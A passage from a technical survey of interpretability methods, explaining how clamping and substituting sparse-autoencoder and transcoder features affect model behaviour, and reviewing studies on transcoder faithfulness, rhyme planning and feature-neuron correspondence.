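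## How substitution and clamping affect the rest of the model

Researchers usually test an explanation by changing one part of the model, through substitution or clamping, and letting the rest run, so the result depends on how later components respond. Substitution replaces the true activation with a dictionary's reconstruction, which discards the error (whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct). Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value and can leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Software often does both in one step, so an effect that seems to come from the feature may come from discarding the error.

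### Keeping or dropping the error term

With $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$ as before, substitution passes on only $\hat{x}$. To clamp feature $k$ from $f_k$ to $f_k'$ and keep the error, one changes the reconstruction and adds $\varepsilon$ back:

$$x' = \hat{x} + (f_k' - f_k)\,d_k + \varepsilon = x + (f_k' - f_k)\,d_k$$

The reconstruction drops out of the result. All that remains is the true activation plus one vector, the new activation minus the old one times the feature's decoder direction. How well the dictionary reconstructs $x$ therefore has no direct bearing on this kind of clamp. If the software decodes the edited features and forgets the error, the later layers receive

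$$x + (f_k' - f_k)\,d_k - \varepsilon$$

The FVU gives the size of the extra change. It is a ratio of squared lengths, so the error's typical length is the square root of the FVU times the length of the centred activation (the activation minus its mean). At an FVU of 0.10, the error is typically $\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 32%, as long as the centred activation. Suppose the centred activation has length 20 and a researcher clamps a feature from 4 to 0. The intended change has length 4, and the dropped error has length 6.3. If the researcher compares the result with the untouched model, they will attribute the effects of both to the feature. A better comparison is with a run that has the substitution but no clamp, although this tests the feature in a model that already behaves differently.

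The same algebra holds for a transcoder, with the MLP's output in place of $x$. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT reached an average FVU of 27.1%, which means its errors are about half as long as the centred MLP outputs.

### How much behaviour survives substitution

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early measurement on a large model. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream at one layer. When they replaced the activations there with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to the level of a model trained with about 10% as much compute. The compute comparison is informative because a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability.

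Replacing every MLP does more damage. Ameisen and colleagues found that the CLT replacement for their 18-layer model, run without error terms, agreed with the original on only half of the test prompts. Those prompts were harder than average because, to exclude "boring" tokens, the researchers kept only those that the original model predicted correctly with confidence below 80%. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, since much of it is easy to predict.

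Errors build up because each layer works on the output of earlier replacements. For per-layer transcoders (PLTs), let $e_\ell$ be the difference between the replacement model's residual stream and the original's on entry to layer $\ell$. For small differences,

$$e_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,e_\ell - \varepsilon_\ell$$

where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the layer's attention and transcoder. Each layer adds an error of its own and also passes on the errors it receives, which it may enlarge. If ten layers each add an error of length 1 and nothing enlarges them, the total length is about 3.2 when the errors are at right angles and 10 when they all point the same way. If each layer also enlarges the incoming error by 10%, the second figure becomes 15.9.

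This approximation leaves out two sources of error. A small difference can push a feature across its threshold, wrongly turning it on or off. The transcoders were also trained on the original model's activations, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that they receive different inputs in the replacement model. A good FVU for each layer therefore doesn't guarantee a good replacement model.

Results were more encouraging for an image model. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into an image in four steps. Each of its first 16 blocks has one MLP for the prompt text and another for the image. The researchers replaced all 32 of these MLPs with transcoders, without error terms. Over 512 prompts, the final latents (the compressed image that a decoder turns into pixels) had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original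 model's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The images kept their composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

When the researchers added the error terms back and froze the attention patterns and normalisation at a single step, the similarity was 0.985 for the first step and 1.000 for the last. The small remaining difference comes from rounding, which later steps can amplify, so nearly all of the drop to 0.784 must come from what the transcoders missed. But this similarity is a more lenient test than next-token agreement, because an image can change in many details and still look like the same picture. The replacement also left three blocks of the same kind and 38 later blocks untouched.

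*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for a language model. For the Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement model has the same top token as the original model 98.7% of the time. The paper uses PLTs to study how Qwen-3 models manage a chat assistant's memory, with separate prompts for extracting facts from a conversation, deciding whether to add, update, delete or leave stored facts, and answering from them.

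The agreement rates don't show that PLTs preserve twice as much behaviour as the CLT above, because these prompts end with the opening of a structured reply, and in the second task only four actions can follow. A replacement model that keeps its error terms also matches the original by construction, so agreement rates are comparable only if both models drop them. Nor does high agreement show that the features cause the model's answers. In the same small model, zeroing the ten most important features for extracting facts lowered the probability of the model's answer by only 0.004 more than zeroing random features did. For the features used to choose what to do with stored facts, the difference was 0.259.

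### How far a clamp reaches

When the error term is kept, every clamp adds a vector to the residual stream, which can affect all later components. The tools differ in which contributions to the stream they change.

| What the researcher clamps or scales | What changes first | What may offset the change or add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE feature | One direction of the whole stream at one layer | Later components that write the same information again |
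| PLT feature | One direction of one MLP's output | Copies of the information from other components |
| CLT feature | One direction at each of several layers | The original MLPs at those layers, if they recompute |
| Attention head | Everything the head writes | Backup heads and other forms of self-repair |

In the earlier example, the plural-subject signal has strength 6, with 4 from a head in layer 3 and 2 from the MLP in layer 5. Zeroing an SAE feature for plural subjects after layer 5 removes all 6, so it is the better test of whether the model needs the information from that point on. Zeroing the matching PLT feature in layer 5 removes only the 2 from the MLP, which makes it the better test of what that MLP contributes.

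Scaling a head by a factor $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha - 1)\,h_i$ to the stream, where $h_i$ is the head's whole output at position $i$. If the head writes both a name and an unrelated punctuation signal, setting $\alpha$ to zero removes both. A feature clamp could remove the name alone if the dictionary has separated the two. However, scaling a head requires no dictionary, so there is no error term to lose.

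### Constrained patching

A CLT feature needs more care because it writes at several layers, and those writes may depend on one another in the original model. For example, a layer-1 feature's decoders might write 1 unit of a signal at layer 2 and another at layer 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP writes its unit only because it reads the one from layer 2. A researcher might try to remove the feature by subtracting 1 at each layer while the model runs. But the first subtraction already stops the layer-3 MLP from writing its unit, so the second leaves −1 where there should be 0. Ameisen and colleagues call this double-counting, and it can become large over many layers.

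Their remedy is constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record the MLP outputs $y^\ell$ and the attention patterns.
2. Choose a last layer $L$ for the intervention. In each layer from the feature's own, $\ell_s$, up to $L$, fix the MLP output at

$$y^\ell + (a' - a)\,W_{dec}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the feature's old and new activations and $W_{dec}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$.

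3. After layer $L$, let the MLPs recompute as usual.

In the example, when $L$ is layer 3, the MLP there stays at its recorded value of 1, and the clamp brings it to 0 as intended.

The experiment doesn't measure the feature's whole effect, because the feature's writes after layer $L$ stay as they were. Moving $L$ to the end of the model would not help, because it would fix every MLP output and leave no MLP free to respond. The method also overwrites knock-on effects inside the chosen range. For example, if the clamp changes a feature in layer 3 and $L$ is 5, the fixed MLP outputs in layers 4 and 5 hide much or all of what that change would have caused. The attention patterns are frozen too, so the test excludes any effect on where heads attend.

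The choice of $L$ visibly changes the results. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for "Analytics" act mainly through later features, in layer 13 and beyond, that promote the letters of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then decline, because once the range includes those layers, the clamp can no longer change the features through which "Analytics" normally acts. In their main tests they picked the $L$ with the largest effect on the output, so the published effects are the largest of several they tried.

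Iterative patching is an alternative that recomputes the CLT features within the range after each change. It includes knock-on effects but has to encode and decode the activations again at every layer, so errors can cascade. Constrained patching is better for checking a particular edge, while iterative patching is better for estimating a feature's total effect according to the CLT.

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so Ameisen and colleagues often use negative multiples of the original activation or unusually high activations. They suspect that their clamps capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features have the role that the graph assigns to them. In the acronym example, the group that promotes the letter A contains one feature, while the group for D contains six. Reversing the A feature's sign had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required −5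 times the original activation. Mao and colleagues found something similar in a model with 8 billion parameters. When they increased the number of zeroed fact-extraction features from 10 to 100, the effect beyond that of random features rose from 0.224 to 0.358. But a larger clamp on a few features is a poor replacement for a normal clamp on many, because it moves the model further from any state it would reach by itself.

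### Damage to other abilities

Clamps can be selective. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The features for the approximate size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 in the last digit would have given 92.

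Clamping features to change one behaviour can also harm unrelated abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues increased the activation of features connected with refusal in Phi-3 Mini. The model resisted more jailbreak attempts, but its scores fell on several benchmarks with no apparent connection to refusal. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make small Gemma models unable to answer questions about dangerous biology. Setting features to zero did not work, but clamping them to negative values did. Clamping a single feature could remove some of the knowledge with little damage outside biology. Clamping many at once removed more, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, an existing method that retrains the model to forget.

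Part of the reason may be interference from fixed weights between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found many pairs of features that never occurred together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, even among the largest positive weights of their CLT. If a researcher switches on a feature in a text where it would never be active, some of these normally idle connections may take effect, and their effects grow with the size of the clamp.

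A feature can also have several legitimate uses. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, Mao and colleagues found a cluster of about ten features near layer 34 that the model uses both to extract facts and to answer from them. They replaced these features' activations with values from an unrelated example. The top prediction changed in 110 of 200 cases when both examples came from the same task, and in 185 of 200 when they put values from an answering example into an extraction prompt. Doing the same to other features in those layers never changed the top prediction. The model never gave the other example's answer, so the cluster seems to hold something about the context that many answers depend on. Clamping it to correct one task would probably disturb the other. Mao and colleagues use such features to diagnose errors rather than to steer the model, because amplifying them proved fragile.

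Damage is easier to count in images because a person can see whether the rest of the scene is still there. Mazur and colleagues tested prompts such as "a white stop sign", for which FLUX.1[schnell] often draws a red sign. They suppressed a feature for red in the image, either alone or with three other features chosen in different ways, by multiplying each feature's activation by −80. One annotator judged 240 images per method without knowing which method had produced each image.

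| Features suppressed | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature alone | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Plus the three that stand out most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| Plus the three most often active together with red | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from an attribution graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

All four of the larger interventions change the same number of features by the same factor, so the choice of features matters a great deal. It is less certain that features chosen from the graph work better than features that are often active together. The difference in colour was not statistically significant, and the difference in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 when a vision-language model labelled the images. For "a blue strawberry", clamping the features from the graph destroyed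 the object every time, perhaps because redness is part of how the model represents a strawberry.

Strength matters just as much. To move a red object from left to right, the researchers raised a feature for "right" and lowered one for "left". At 3 times the original activation, 98.8% of the compositions stayed the same. At 10 times, the object moved in 85% of the images, and at 30 times, 59 of 80 images were degraded beyond recognition. The useful range of strengths is therefore narrow, and an experiment at a single strength could easily miss it.

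These interventions also replace the clamped feature's MLP with its transcoder, so they combine clamping with substitution. When the researchers suppressed a reflection feature in layer 11, the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of the 44 images where the reflection faded. As a control, they suppressed two unimportant features in the same layer, at the same strength and with the same transcoder in place. This changed none of 85 images, so the substitution did no visible harm in that layer. When they suppressed a reflection feature in layer 12, the surface stayed intact in only 18 of 48 cases, which suggests that this feature is more entangled with the surface.

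### Steering a rhyme

One of the best-known clamping experiments tested whether a model plans ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," as the first line of a couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green" at each position in turn. The last word of the second line changed only when they did this at the line break. In 25 other poems, injecting a feature for a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time, although the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined.

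*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested how far this result extends to open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and open CLTs. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. At each position, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected one for a different rhyme, at eight strengths. The table gives the best result for the injected word in each of seven set-ups.

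| Model | CLT features | Rhyme | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 0.000000048 | 0.482 | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 0.0000011 | 0.853 | 806,260 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000027 | 0.0091 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.000000029 | 0.0000045 | 157 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.00000011 | 0.0000018 | 16.4 |
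| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000027 | 0.0000015 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000021 | 0.00000082 | 3.8 |

The best ratios differ by more than six orders of magnitude. Only the first two interventions would regularly change what the model writes. A ratio of 157 sounds impressive, but the word still appears less than once in 200,000 attempts. If a clamp adds $\Delta$ to one token's logit and leaves the others alone, its probability goes from $p$ to

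$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

For a very small $p$, the ratio $p'/p$ is close to $e^\Delta$, so a $\Delta$ of about 5 multiplies the probability by 157. The same $\Delta$ raises a word's probability from 10% to about 95%, a ratio of only 9.5. The ratio is larger, and the change matters less, for words that were less likely to begin with. Jacopin therefore recommends reporting the probabilities themselves along with the text the model produces.

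Jacopin attributes the differences to the CLTs rather than the models. The evidence is mixed, because most of the set-ups change the model along with the CLT. Within one set-up on Qwen3-0.6B, choosing a different feature to inject raised the ratio from 3.5 to 33,860. The best strength also ranged from 1 to 25. The choice of feature and strength can therefore account for much of the spread. Jacopin adds the decoder vectors at all layers from the feature's own onward, so double-counting may also affect the size of the results.

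In six of the seven set-ups, the intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh only at the token before it. Intervening at the line breaks had no effect. Clamping random features also had its largest effect at the last token, because a change there has a direct path to the next word's logit. The position of the effect was therefore not specific to the rhyme features, though its strength was in the first two set-ups. The features the clamp was meant to suppress were already inactive at the position where it worked, so setting each one to $-s$ suppressed nothing and only added $-s\,d_k$ to the stream, a value the feature could never produce.

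These prompts left the model only one word to write, so Jacopin also stopped them at the line break and let the models compose the whole last line. On Gemma with the smaller of its two CLTs, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. With "around" injected, a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out.", which still ends in the original rhyme.

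In a last test without a CLT, Jacopin copied the residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into another that differed only in the rhyme ending its third line. The second poem's last line took on the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the strongest evidence against planning at the line break because a poor choice of features can't explain the negative result, but it covers only Gemma 2 2B.

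The results do not refute the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a far larger model, and Hanna and Ameisen found that signs of planning grow with model size. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote, which favours features that act just before the word appears, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs through attribution graphs. But no outside group has been able to repeat the original experiment, because it relied on a private model and CLT.

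### When a clamp changes nothing else

In a language model, a clamp can't affect earlier layers. It also can't affect earlier tokens, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. If the researcher keeps the error term and only scales the feature, for example to zero, the clamp makes no direct change at tokens where the feature is inactive, because $f_k' = f_k = 0$. The clamp therefore leaves the output unchanged on a text where the feature is never active. Substitution can change the output even on such a text, because it alters the activations at every token with a reconstruction error. Setting a feature to a fixed positive value alters the activations at every token where the feature would have had a different value.

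Where the feature is active, a later component that reads direction $v$ receives an extra input of

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(f_k' - f_k)\;v^\top d_k$$

with the normalisation divisor $\sigma$ held fixed. This is zero only if $v$ is at right angles to $d_k$. Superposition makes exact right angles unlikely, but a threshold can absorb a small input, which favours weak clamps over strong ones.

The divisor will usually change as well. If the stream has length 10 and a clamp adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the new length is about 11.2, and every other signal in the stream shrinks by about 11% when the next component reads it. Heads at later positions may also attend to different tokens, since a change at one token alters its attention scores relative to those of the others. Clamping an active feature therefore leaves the rest of the model approximately unchanged at best, and only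 if nothing else the model does on that text relies on the feature.

Researchers can't tell from the algebra whether a given clamp meets these conditions, so they have to measure its side effects on unrelated tasks. Clamping a random feature with a change of the same length shows how much damage any change of that size would do. If the clamp drops the error term, they also need a run with the substitution alone.

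## Whether a transcoder computes as the MLP does

Training rewards a transcoder for matching an MLP's output, regardless of how it computes that output. A transcoder can therefore have readable features and a small error on ordinary text while using a different mechanism from the MLP, and the two may then disagree on unusual text. An SAE models a representation rather than a computation, so if its features are readable and rebuild the activation, they are a valid description of what the activation contains, even if they are awkward for following the computation. Olah argues that researchers underestimated this difference when they moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024.

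### A feature that memorises one data point

Olah's example is an MLP that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder with a tanh sparsity penalty recovers almost exactly these neurons. Olah then adds a special data point $p$, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, and makes it 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature, which contributes

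$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

to the output. This feature recognises $p$ and writes $p$. Nothing in the MLP corresponds to it, because the MLP treats $p$ like any other input.

If $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, the feature's activation at $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so it writes the correct output, (1, 1, 1), in the first three places. One active feature has replaced three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If the first input then drops to 0.9, the MLP's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's activation falls to 0.9, and if the ordinary features remain inactive, as they are at $p$, the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The second and third outputs depend on the first input in the transcoder, but not in the MLP.

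These features form only if some data point recurs and training also rewards sparsity. In Olah's tests, the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity reward determined how much the transcoder memorised. Transcoders for language models usually meet both conditions, because web text is full of licences, notices and other repeated passages. But the language model may also memorise such passages, and then a feature for one of them would be faithful. We can't tell from the feature alone whether the language model has memorised the passage.

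### Matching the Jacobian

The MLP and the transcoder give the same output at $p$, but their Jacobians differ there. For the first three inputs and outputs of the example, they are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore proposes adding the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss. In the example this comes to 6, because six entries are off by 1. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would be too expensive, but the same quantity can be estimated from random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

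$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v \rVert^2$$

With this term in the loss, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three inputs involved in $p$ were still slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also satisfy the new term without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to an L1 penalty, but its steep slope can correct the Jacobian. The tanh penalty discourages this more than L1 does because it is closer to counting active features.

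A perfect match may not be desirable if the MLP uses superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the MLP's Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A good explanation should ignore the small ones. All of this comes from an informal note, and Olah asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

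### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) must compute each MLP's output from that MLP's own input. This limits how far it can diverge from the model, because it can't merge two steps into one. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) must also match every MLP's output, but it can diverge further because it may compute a late MLP's output from an earlier MLP's input.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small model to see whether a CLT would use this freedom. They set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

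$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a and b differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with c and d. The second MLP has a single neuron that combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It outputs 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

A CLT and a PLT trained on all 16 possible inputs both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The PLT's second layer read only the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT activated no second-layer features. In the version analysed in detail, it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four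 activated on cases where an XOR is false.

Intervening between the layers shows the difference. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the model has $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. If we set $e$ to 0 before the second MLP reads it, the model's output becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the CLT's version, the output stays at 1 because it depends directly on the first layer's features.

The loss favours the lookup table because an active feature can write to another layer with almost no added sparsity penalty. When the expression is true, an explanation that keeps both steps needs at least one active feature in each layer, while the CLT needs only one in total. A TopK CLT limits the number of active features, and an extra decoder doesn't add to that count. The tanh penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Nine decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{9}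 = 3$, whereas the lengths for nine separate features would sum to 9. The tanh also levels off, so the reduction in penalty can be even larger.

The same reduced penalty lets a CLT merge a chain of layers that only amplify one signal, which is the reason for using CLTs. Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer's decoder separately, so that a feature with nine decoders is penalised as much as nine features, or limiting how many later layers a feature can write to, but they tested neither. In an informal trial on Qwen-3, the first change reportedly made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

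Memorising is unusually easy with only 16 inputs, whereas a lookup table for ordinary language might need far too many features. The toy example proves that the loss can reward skipping a step, but not that it does so in a language model.

### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs skip steps in language models, they should rely disproportionately on early features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 of them active. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The PLTs, which were also trained jointly with a single summed loss, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer decoders rather than from GPT-2's activations.

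They also built attribution graphs for 60 prompts on Gemma-2-2B, using an open cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the Gemma Scope per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In the PLT graphs, the share of positive contributions to the top token grew steadily with depth. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the positive contributions came from the first two layers.

Skipped steps would produce both results, but a faithful CLT would also shift towards early layers whenever it merged a true amplification chain. The effect may also vary between CLTs. For example, in the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 16 had more active features than the average layer.

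The most specific evidence concerns the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. The PLT graph contains two groups of late features at the word "or". One promotes forms of "sell". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form. On this account, the prediction comes mostly from general grammar, with the remainder from a few features that detect the licence.

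The CLT graph also has features for "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers that detect particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. A researcher using this graph would conclude that the model looks up the licence without using its general grammar.

Lange and colleagues checked whether the missing features are real. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and were never active in 20 control prompts. Clamping them to −0.7 times their activation changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same clamp led to words such as "publishing" and "printing". The model therefore seems to have a general mechanism for verb forms, which can affect the licence text. But the features never take negative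 values, so the clamp is weaker evidence of how much the normal prediction depends on them. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the PLT may be wrong. The model might really use a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT is faithful and the PLT has added structure that plays no part in the prediction. The two graphs can't both be complete accounts of the same computation, and there is no independent record of that computation to check them against.

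### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In Olah's toy model, we know the right answer because the MLP's neurons are the mechanism. A real MLP's neurons are also known, even if their meanings are not, and Shabalin and Piotrowski use them as a reference point. Their study follows Arora and colleagues' finding that a small circuit of neurons can account for a behaviour about as well as a circuit of learned features. The units of a neuron circuit avoid Olah's problem because they are part of the MLP itself, not a replacement for it. Transcoder features would share this advantage if they turned out to be neurons.

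Comparing the two takes some preparation, because a neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{up}$. Write $g$ and $u$ for what they read from the input $x$. The activation is $\phi(g)\,u$, and for large positive $g$ it is close to $g\,u$, with gradient

$$\nabla_x (g\,u) = u\,w_{gate} + g\,w_{up}$$

The gradient is $4(w_{up} + w_{gate})$ when $g$ and $u$ are both 4, and $4(w_{up} - w_{gate})$ when $g$ is 4 and $u$ is −4. A strongly active neuron therefore responds to one of two directions, depending on the sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat such a neuron as two units, which write in opposite directions.

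They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder is close to one of these input directions and its decoder is close to the same neuron's output direction. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. They looked for such features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives some of the results. Its first two percentage columns cover a single layer two thirds of the way through each model, at the 0.6 threshold. The last two are averages over each half of the model, at the 0.7 threshold.

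| Transcoder | % of features | % of activations | % of activations, first half | % of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5 | 47.1 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 57.7 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 64.9 | 24 | 34 |
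| Gemma 2 2B (CLT) | 28.7 | 49.3 | 43 | 35 |

Neuron features usually make up a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of a transcoder's activity depends heavily on the layer and the threshold. Across all 13 transcoders, their average share in the second half of the model ranges from 14% to 59%.

They also appear in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for eight of nine transcoders, and removing the less influential nodes barely changed that share. In the first third, they never made up more than 33%.

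Two case studies support the idea that transcoder features copy MLP neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for position within a line of text, which help a model predict line breaks, each follow the activity of a single neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 28 neurons important for addition in one layer lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a Llama Scope transcoder with 131,072 features for that layer, removing the 87 features that write to the same subspace lowers it to 30.6%.

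Of those 87 features, 63 closely match neurons and 24 match them less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the 24 weaker matches to incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But accuracy was 75.2% when only the 63 close matches were removed and 30.6% when all 87 were. The weaker matches may therefore partly compensate when the close ones are removed.

### Which features match the MLP's Jacobian

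A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix $d_k e_k^\top$ per active feature, so one can test which features make it resemble the MLP's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the resemblance by the cosine similarity of the two matrices, flattened into vectors. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other features together scored only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of six Gemma transcoders. An MLP reduced to as many of its neurons as the transcoder has active features scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

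This test favours neurons somewhat, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, and a feature that copies a neuron automatically matches one of those terms. Superposition is also a reason not to expect a score of 1. But on Olah's account, a real feature spread over ten neurons should correspond to a large singular value, so it should match a noticeable part of the Jacobian. Superposition alone therefore doesn't explain why the remaining features match so little of it.

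They also found that, in two open CLTs, features with a larger share of their decoder length in later layers resembled neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They see this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which would fit the skipped steps in the toy CLT. But a feature that several layers really compute together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

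A further experiment tested whether a good fit implies the same units by training new gated MLPs, the students, to imitate a gated MLP from Gemma 3 4B, the teacher. At the same width, a student reached an FVU of 0.023 but contained matches for only 72.6% of the teacher's neurons. A student with an eighth as many neurons contained matches for only 0.9%, yet its FVU was just 0.152. This illustrates Olah's concern in a real MLP, since a network can reproduce most of the output with almost none of the same parts.

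### Stability across training runs

Features that reflect the MLP should recur when a researcher retrains the transcoder with another random seed. In TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, most of the features that recur are neuron features. The number of recurring features grows slowly with transcoder size. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 units when each neuron is counted twice.

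JumpReLU transcoders, the kind used in Gemma Scope, give quite different results. The table compares dictionaries with about 262,000 features, all for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Training | Neuron features | Features that recur in another seed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, main code | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, second code | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU, second code | 13,000 | 67,000 |

Even if every neuron feature recurred, neuron features would make up at most a fifth of the stable features in the JumpReLU transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski state in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but they do not explain the other stable features, which number at least 54,000. Some of these might reflect real structure spread over several neurons. They might also be artifacts of the training method with no basis in the MLP.

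Comparing the trained encoders with their initial weights shows the same contrast. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features end up almost at right angles to their random starting directions. Those of other features keep a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs, so many of these other features have learned little. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that are ever active moved far from where they started. The strongest version of the claim therefore holds for one training recipe but can't be assumed for the other.

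### Neurons as a replacement model

If neurons carry the computation, one can try to build a replacement model directly from them. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 32 to 128 most active neurons in each layer at each token and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B this failed at first, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than always returning the mean. They then trained a linear map to correct each layer's pruned output.

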